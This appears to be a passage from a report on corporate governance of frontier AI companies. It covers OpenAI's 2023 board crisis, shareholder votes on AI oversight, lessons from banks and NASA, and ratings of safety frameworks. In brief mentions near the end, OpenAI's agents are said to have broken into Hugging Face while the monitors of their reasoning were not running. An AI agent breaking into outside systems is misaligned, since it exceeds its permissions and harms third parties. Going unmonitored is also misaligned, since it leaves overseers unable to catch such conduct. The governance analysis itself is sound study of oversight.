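Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave Sutskever screenshots and other material, and that he sent the board a 52-page memo. McCauley later testified that the directors' concerns included resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from other senior leaders. "We had real doubts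 that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

The directors and people close to them have described several things that Altman did not tell the board, or told it wrongly:

- He did not tell the directors beforehand that OpenAI was launching ChatGPT.
- He did not disclose that he owned OpenAI's startup fund.
- He did not mention the unapproved test in India. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that a director heard about it from an employee.
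- He said the joint safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that it had approved only one, also according to Hagey.
- He misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board, after Toner had published a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI's approach to safety.

#### Four days in November

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day without giving examples of what he had done. Microsoft learned of it minutes before the public did.

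Microsoft could not overrule the directors, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology, so it could offer the staff the same work at Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered jobs to Altman and Brockman and then to everyone else at OpenAI. More than 750 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. The employees also stood to lose a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some investors explored suing the directors.

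The board lost its own allies too. Murati texted Altman that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this", and her signature was the first on the staff letter. By Sunday night the directors had replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday Sutskever signed the letter, which demanded that the board reverse the decision he had helped make. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and the other three directors who had voted against Altman left.

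#### The review and the trial

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, it found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to remove him to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI has not published the full report.

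Testimony in 2026 complicated that finding. Murati said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that she said no when asked whether Altman was telling the truth. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She called this a "misalignment" between the two men, which leaves some room for an honest misunderstanding.

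The trial also weakened the staff letter as evidence of confidence in Altman. Campbell testified that she signed it because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Nobody knows how many other signatories shared her reasons.

A jury rejected Musk's suit that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman. Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI, and his lawyers chose much of the evidence, but the witnesses faced penalties for lying and OpenAI's lawyers could question them.

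#### Competing readings

Microsoft's offer and the threatened share sale clearly weakened the directors' position, but the offer was powerful only because so many employees were willing to leave. Some people see the episode as investors defeating a board that cared about safety. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors just did not want his "hand on agi", which suggests they were thinking about the mission.

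Others see an ordinary quarrel among executives. Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related". Nadella testified that nobody had given him a clear reason for the dismissal, and suggested there may have been some jealousy on the board, according to The Slop, a news website.

The evidence best fits the third reading, that the directors had a serious reason to act but had not prepared. WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety is hard to maintain if some of the disputed statements were about safety reviews. A director who cannot believe the chief executive's account of those reviews cannot oversee safety, even if no product has yet proved dangerous. But the directors gave staff and investors no evidence to weigh against their loyalty to Altman, and they relied on an interim chief executive, Murati, who did not support them in public. Field reported that,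 according to Toner's testimony, Murati had waited to see which side would win without realizing that her own support could decide it.

Before a board dismisses a chief executive, it should have written reasons that it can share, a successor who has agreed to defend the decision, and a plan to call the company's main investor and supplier of computing power within the hour. Even these steps might not have been enough at OpenAI. McCauley told the court that the episode was a reason for stronger government regulation.

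### Shareholder votes on AI risk

Under the usual US rules, someone who has owned $2,000 of a listed company's shares for three years can submit a proposal for a vote at its annual meeting. The vote is normally only advisory. This route has recently become less reliable because the SEC has been changing its position on when a company may leave a proposal off the ballot, as Manifest's *Disney Defeat* (2026) explains.

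When a founder votes against a shareholder proposal, the total understates support among other shareholders. If a founder has 61% of the votes and opposes a proposal that gets 15% in total, all of that support came from the other 39%, so 15/39, or 38%, of the other votes were in favor. In general, if total support is *s* and the founder casts a fraction *f* of the votes, all against, support among everyone else is *s* / (1 − *f*).

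The table applies this correction to votes at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Alphabet's figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which removes all of the company's ten-vote shares, most of which belong to Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Meta's totals come from corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. The adjusted Meta figures assume that Mark Zuckerberg cast 60.8% of the votes. His actual share of the votes cast was higher because some other shareholders did not vote, so the adjusted figures are minimums.

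| Company and meeting | What shareholders asked for | Total support | Support without founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2026 | A report on oversight of the data it uses for AI | 12.2% | About 38% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | About 29% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | About 12% |
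| Meta, May 2026 | A report on oversight of the data it uses for AI | 10.2% | At least 26% |
| Meta, May 2026 | A report on linking executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | At least 9% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on where it gets data for AI | About 36% | Similar, as no founder has control |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A new board committee on AI | About 10% | About 11% |

A similar proposal about AI data got about 36% support at Microsoft, close to the estimated 38% at Alphabet, which suggests that the correction is reasonable. The estimate still assumes that all holders of ten-vote shares voted against the proposal, and Alphabet does not publish results by type of share.

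Founders' votes only partly explain why shareholder proposals on AI oversight fail. Outside shareholders at Alphabet are willing to oppose the board, and an estimated 96% of their votes supported giving every share one vote. Yet only about 12% supported writing AI oversight into the audit committee's charter, the proposal most relevant to safety teams. Its supporters complained that Alphabet had removed oversight of civil and human rights from two committees' charters in October 2025, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Alphabet replied that its board already had technical expertise and a new Risk and Compliance Committee.

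Support for Meta's data proposal has barely changed, from 9.93% in an earlier vote, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, to 10.2% in 2026. A proposal on responsible AI at Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company with a powerful founder, also failed in June 2026. About 86% of the votes were against it, but an estimated 27% of independent shareholders supported it (McLauchlan, 2026, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*).

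Founders' votes can also keep a proposal from coming back. Under thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020, a company can generally leave out a proposal that shareholders have recently voted on twice if it got less than 15% of the vote the second time. At Alphabet, a proposal would need about 46% of the votes outside the ten-vote shares to reach 15%. The data proposal got about 12% in both 2025 and 2026, so Alphabet may be able to leave it out in 2027.

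None of the proposals in the table covered whether directors see the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, or whether a safety team has enough people. A shareholder could ask a company to publish how many times its safety committee met without the chief executive, and how many models the committee reviewed before release. Those figures would reveal little to a competitor, so a board would find the request harder to refuse.

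### Meta's settlement over children's safety

Meta had opposed shareholders' requests about child safety for years. In May 2026, the campaign group Proxy Impact asked the company to study whether it could tie senior executives' pay to improvements in child safety (*Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation*, 2026). The proposal got 3.4% of the vote.

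Less than three months later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. It agreed to pay up to about $18.59 billion and took a third-quarter charge of $9.89 billion, according to Meta (2026). The charge equals about two weeks of its revenue.

The activists had identified a risk that turned out to be very expensive. They lost in May partly because of Zuckerberg's votes, but their proposal may also have won only about a tenth of the other votes. Earlier requests for a report on child safety had done better, so some opponents may have worried about children but disliked using bonuses to address the problem. Others may have expected the platforms to earn more than any settlement would cost. Attorneys general used their power to sue to achieve what the activists could not with a minority of the votes.

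Meta's next change will weaken outside shareholders' position. It plans to create non-voting shares in January 2027 and give every shareholder one for each share they own. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), entities linked to Zuckerberg held 56.1% of the votes and approved the plan in writing on October 20, so nobody else needed to vote. A committee of independent directors had unanimously recommended it. Unless the new charter limits such sales, Zuckerberg could sell all his non-voting shares and cut his economic stake from about 13.5% to under 7% without losing any votes.

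### Lawsuits and selling

Shareholders can sometimes win changes through a lawsuit that they could not win by a vote. In 2025 Alphabet settled a suit in which shareholders accused its directors of failing to oversee compliance with competition law. The company agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a board committee for risk and compliance. Alphabet later cited this committee when it opposed the AI oversight proposal. The committee could be a natural place to send safety findings from Google DeepMind, though it was created for a different problem and met only once in 2025.

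Lawsuits can also make information public even when the plaintiff loses. Without Musk's suit, the public would not have Murati's sworn account of the skipped safety review. Investors cannot count on this, because most suits over failed oversight end before anyone has to testify. The information also comes late. Murati testified more than two years after Altman's dismissal, when most of the people involved had left.

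Investors can also be sued. Musk accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach its duties as a charity (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*). The claim failed, but a careful investor in a nonprofit-controlled company would still record what it asks the directors to do.

Selling is the simplest response to a lab that neglects safety, and probably the least effective, because someone else has to buy the shares and is likely to care less. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models the choice between selling and voting. It finds that if most shareholders care even slightly about harm to others and own a broad range of companies, voting leads to the best result for society, while selling generally does not. But the model assumes that a majority of shareholders can win a vote. At Meta and SpaceX they cannot, so shareholders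 there lack the more effective option.

A large investor may do better by threatening not to buy into the next funding round. If a lab needs new money every year, an investor could agree to take part only if the safety team undergoes an outside review. This works best if several investors ask for the same thing.

### What investors gain from speed and lose from accidents

Whether investors would use these powers to make AI safer depends partly on what else they own. The invented lab described earlier could earn $2 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that would destroy its entire $100 billion value. An investor who owns 1% of the lab and nothing else would want the early release, because they would gain $20 million from it and lose $10 million on average from the risk.

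Suppose the investor also owns 1% of many other companies, which would together lose $300 billion in the accident. That adds an expected loss of $30 million, so the investor is $20 million better off if the lab waits. Pension funds and index funds own shares in this way, so they have a financial reason to want caution even if they care only about returns.

There is a little evidence that such investors act on this reasoning. Azar, Duro and colleagues found in 2021 that companies tended to have lower carbon emissions where the three largest index fund managers owned more of their shares, though this does not prove that the managers caused the lower emissions. At Alphabet, however, the outside shareholders, who include many diversified funds, overwhelmingly rejected the proposal on AI oversight.

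An investor who owns shares in rival labs loses less when one of them delays. If a delay costs one lab $2 billion but sends $1.5 billion of that to a competitor, an investor with 1% of each loses $5 million, compared with $20 million if it owned only 1% of the delayed lab. Microsoft, which invested in Anthropic in late 2025 while still owning part of OpenAI, is somewhat in this position. But Microsoft also sells computing power, so it would lose money if every lab slowed down. Investors with shares in several labs might be good at getting them to adopt the same safety standard, although lawyers would worry that competition authorities could treat an agreed delay as collusion.

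Investors who plan to sell soon have an incentive to favor faster releases. If an accident is equally likely at any time in the three years after a release, an investor who sells after six months bears only a sixth of the risk. The seller would bear the rest of the cost through a lower share price if buyers knew the lab was careless, but buyers know even less than the directors about what the safety team has found.

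Recent investor pressure on Amazon has been about money. SOC Investment Group (2026) has proposed that the company report what it earns on its data centers, its own models and its stakes in AI labs. The group notes that Amazon expects to spend around $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, and that its free cash flow over the past twelve months was minus $42 billion. Amazon's shares fell 7% after it reported higher spending than analysts had expected. Such pressure could slow AI development by making companies build fewer data centers. It could also make them try to sell more from their existing models as quickly as possible, and leave less money for staff whose work brings in no revenue.

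## How to tell whether oversight works

The absence of a catastrophe is one of the weakest signs that oversight works, because catastrophes are rare even at careless companies. Better evidence comes from industries that have tried similar arrangements for longer, and from records of what a company's overseers have done.

### What a clean record proves

If each of a company's releases has the same independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of 30 releases without one is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. A record of 30 clean releases therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above roughly 1 in 10 per release. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean releases, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 clean releases, or 90 years at one release every 110 days.

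A clean record also does little to distinguish a careful company from a careless one. If the risk per release is 0.1% at the careful company and 1% at the careless one, the careful company has a 97% chance of getting through 30 releases safely, and the careless one has a 74% chance. After 30 safe releases, someone who initially thought a company equally likely to be either type should be only 57% confident that it is careful.

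Real releases differ, which makes the record even less informative. Each new model can do more than the last, so 30 safe releases of weaker models are little evidence that the next one will be safe. Directors can also count smaller incidents, which happen more often, but the count depends on how hard a company looks for them. A company with good monitoring could easily report more incidents than one with none.

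### Risk officers and risk committees at banks

Banks are a useful comparison because many have risk officers and board risk committees, and their share prices give researchers a daily measure of risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), Ellul and Yerramilli scored 72 listed US banking groups, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets, on the strength of their risk controls. The score combined six measures, including whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives and how often the board's risk committee met. They measured risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year.

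Banks whose risk function scored one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had falls on bad days that were about 10.6% smaller in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the falls were 5.4% to 13.2% smaller, depending on the method. The average fall on these days was 4.7%, so a stronger risk function would go with a modestly smaller fall of 4.1% to 4.4%.

A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, so the officer may not be the cause of the lower risk. The 13.2% estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences in culture but not of a bank's decision to become more cautious. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such decisions could not explain the whole result, but they acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

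They also found that banks with the worst losses in the 1998 Russian crisis did not strengthen their risk management afterwards any more than other banks did. An AI company's directors should not assume that a bad incident will lead managers to fix the underlying weakness.

The risk officer's reporting line may matter too. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) studied up to 372 US banks. Those whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. This supports giving a safety officer direct access to directors, although boards that wanted to hear from their risk officers may have been better in other ways. The study also measured results for shareholders, not harm to others.

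#### What happened when the law required them

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test of causation by requiring listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and compared those that the law forced to change with those that already complied.

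The new committees had no detectable effect on risk, and weak evidence suggested that appointing a risk officer increased it. Comparing banks just above and just below the size thresholds also showed no effect. However, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) later wrote that too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to test risk officers this way.

Banks may have treated the requirement as a nuisance, or appointed people unqualified to catch serious problems. Some may have taken more risk because the committee made them more confident. The study cannot rule out a small benefit, and its results apply mainly to banks that had not chosen to have a committee. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) also found that setting up a committee did not reduce risk on average, but argued that a committee can still be valuable to a bank. Value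 to the company is less reassuring in the case of an AI company, because its risks fall mostly on the public.

These results are compatible if the authority of risk staff matters more than whether a company has them. Ellul and Yerramilli measured pay, rank, expertise and activity, while the Dodd-Frank study mostly tested whether a committee or an officer existed. The committees that six AI companies have promised under the White House Accord resemble the ones Dodd-Frank required, so creating them will probably achieve little by itself.

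### NASA after the Columbia accident

A long record without accidents can be weak evidence that oversight works. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA reorganized its safety work and flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle. Columbia broke up on the next mission, in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request.

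The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff depended on funding from the programs they were supposed to check. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA made changes along these lines and set up a separate engineering and safety center. The shuttle then flew 22 more missions safely before it retired in 2011.

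Those 22 flights do not show that the new organization worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had a 68% chance of completing 22 more without a loss. It had also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and begun inspecting each shuttle in orbit, so the reorganization would not be the only cause of any improvement.

NASA's decision to launch the shuttle Discovery in July 2006 is better evidence. The agency's chief safety officer and chief engineer formally recommended against the launch because foam might again come off the tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and launched anyway, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery landed safely, which does not prove that Griffin was right, but the objections had reached him and he had to answer them. After any release, whatever the outcome,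 an AI company's board can check whether objections reached the person making the decision and whether that person had to answer them.

### Committees and disclosure in dangerous industries

Board environmental committees are similar to safety committees. *Environmental Performance and Executive Compensation* (Berrone and Gomez-Mejia, 2009) studied 469 US companies in polluting industries and found that those with an environmental committee did not reward chief executives for good environmental results any more than those without one. It concluded that the committees were largely symbolic. The finding concerns pay, so the committees may have reduced pollution in other ways. Companies also chose whether to have a committee, so it is hard to tell what effect the committees had.

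The evidence for publishing safety records is stronger. Since 2010, US law has required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public elsewhere. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines the rule did not cover. The requirement reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by about 13%. The study suggests that showing investors safety figures can change what managers do.

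### How AI companies score

The nonprofit SaferAI produced the most detailed rating of AI companies' safety frameworks. Its December 2025 assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for something a framework did not mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Cohere also scored lowest on governance, at 7%, and Anthropic highest, at 49%.

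Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored well for having a board committee oversee risk, with 90% each. Anthropic scored 25% because its framework at the time sent reports to the board but did not name a risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. On internal audit, seven companies scored zero and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. On external audit, the Abu Dhabi company G42 scored 90% for promising a yearly audit, but that score deserves some caution because SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

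The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers more than frameworks. Seven outside experts used company documents, news reports and a survey to grade nine companies, although not every expert graded every subject. On governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B and OpenAI a C, while xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

| Company | Governance score, 2025 | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit | Governance grade, July 2026 |
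|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% | 75% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 50% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | F |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | C− |

The two ratings measure different things. xAI scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind for its framework but much lower in the index. Three of the index's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's structure. Anthropic's B therefore reflects how its staff can raise concerns more than how its directors respond to them.

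Both ratings also predate important events. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which was written before the company dropped its commitment to pause. The index used evidence up to June 3, 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Why good documents can mislead

A company can write a good policy and not follow it. xAI promised in its draft framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. The draft also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the limits on cyber capabilities, and the final framework, published in August 2025, left the limits out.

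OpenAI had publicly stressed that monitoring AI systems inside the company was important. According to Not For Private Gain, it acknowledged after the Hugging Face breach that it had not been running the monitors that read its models' reasoning on the tests involved. Someone rating OpenAI from its documents could not have discovered this.

A company with good internal practices may score badly because it describes them only briefly. Companies also earn credit under SaferAI's method for promising a process, regardless of its quality, so a company could score well on external audit and then hire an auditor who knows little about AI.

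Companies get better ratings for making detailed promises, but state laws give them a reason to make fewer. A company can lose marks for deleting a promise it never expected to keep, even if the shorter document is more honest.

Independent checks would help show which documents to believe, but they have mostly covered models and computer security. In December 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found little evidence that anyone was checking AI companies' governance or their compliance with their own frameworks.

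Documents are most useful for finding gaps. If a framework does not name anyone who can stop a release, a director should ask who can. A similar question might have helped at Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

### Five signs to look for, and how to fake them

Records of what overseers did are harder to fake than policies, but managers who know what a board counts can still influence the numbers.

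To track refusals and delays, the committee should log every model it receives, with the launch date planned before the review and the actual one. Managers could fake a delay by proposing a date they knew the engineers would miss. They could also hide a refusal by withdrawing a model just before the committee voted. Comparing the log with the engineers' own schedule would reveal both.

**Time from finding to board** is the time between a staff member first noticing a serious problem and a director hearing about it. The easiest way to improve the figure is to count from a later date. OpenAI's safety committee was involved in the Hugging Face case by July 24, 2026. Directors therefore heard within four days counting from July 20, when the company connected its agents to the breach, within 27 days counting from the alert on June 27, and within 59 days counting from May 26, when staff noticed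 signs of the problem. A board should use the earliest date and look at its slowest cases as well as the average. Managers could also shorten the time by sending directors every minor alert, so the committee should check that someone explained which ones mattered.

Hours worked, money spent and the number of people whose pay and promotion the committee decides are better measures of an oversight committee's resources than headcount and budget. A company could claim that ten people support the committee when each works on it for an hour a month, or announce a large budget that members need a manager's permission to spend.

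The share of audit findings that managers have closed can be high while serious problems remain. If auditors report 40 problems and managers fix 38, the completion rate is 95%, but the two left might be that nobody can quickly stop a training run and that the logs of who used a model are incomplete. Managers can also raise the rate by persuading auditors to lower a problem's severity rating, or by closing a problem once they have a plan to fix it. The auditor should retest each serious problem before closing it, and tell the board how long the oldest one has been open.

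If oversight works, the committee should be able to point to models, tests or safeguards that changed because of its questions. Managers could leave an obvious flaw in the first draft for the committee to find, so an outside evaluator could choose several decisions at random, compare the first submission with the final version and judge whether the change reduced any danger. The evaluator should also look for objections that the committee heard and rejected, because a good committee will sometimes have sound reasons to go ahead despite them.

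All five figures are much harder to fake together than any one alone. A delay that managers invented will probably not lead to any change in the model, and a committee with no staff is unlikely to have found many problems itself. Directors should be suspicious if one figure improves sharply while the others stay the same.

### The five signs at OpenAI

OpenAI has the fullest public record of what its board's safety committee has done, largely because of a lawsuit, its agreements with two attorneys general and its own incident reports. The table shows the evidence from that record on each sign.

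| Sign | What is public | What outsiders cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and delays | The committee's chair testified to two formal requests for delay, and to other delays caused by its questions | Which models, how long, how many reviews there were, and what has happened since May 2026 |
| Time from finding to board | The committee was overseeing the Hugging Face review by July 24 | When anyone first told it about the agents |
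| Staff and budget | The company must give the nonprofit reasonable resources, but critics found no dedicated oversight staff in September | The budget, the hours of any borrowed staff and any private arrangements |
| Audit findings closed | The company must have an independent audit and risk committee, and has announced fixes since the breach | Whether auditors have examined safety decisions, what they found and whether anyone retested the fixes |
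| Decisions changed | OpenAI has paused training and halted a model's rollout over safety concerns | Whether the safety committee caused or changed any of these decisions |

The committee clearly deserves credit only in the first row, and the evidence there is the sworn testimony of its own chair. The second row is the most worrying, because the committee may have learned of the agents only after the breach. The other rows are mostly blank, so they should not count as failures, but they also give an investor or regulator no reason for confidence.

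OpenAI may look worse than its competitors partly because more is known about it. A company whose committee had never delayed a model or reviewed an incident might have less on the public record and fewer critics. Anyone comparing companies should therefore ask each for the same records.

OpenAI could publish more in the annual public report on its progress towards its mission, which its agreements with the attorneys general require. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the first report to describe the committee's part in its safety decisions. The group also wanted OpenAI to release the nonprofit board's written resolution setting out the committee's authority, which would help outsiders judge whether the committee is doing its job.
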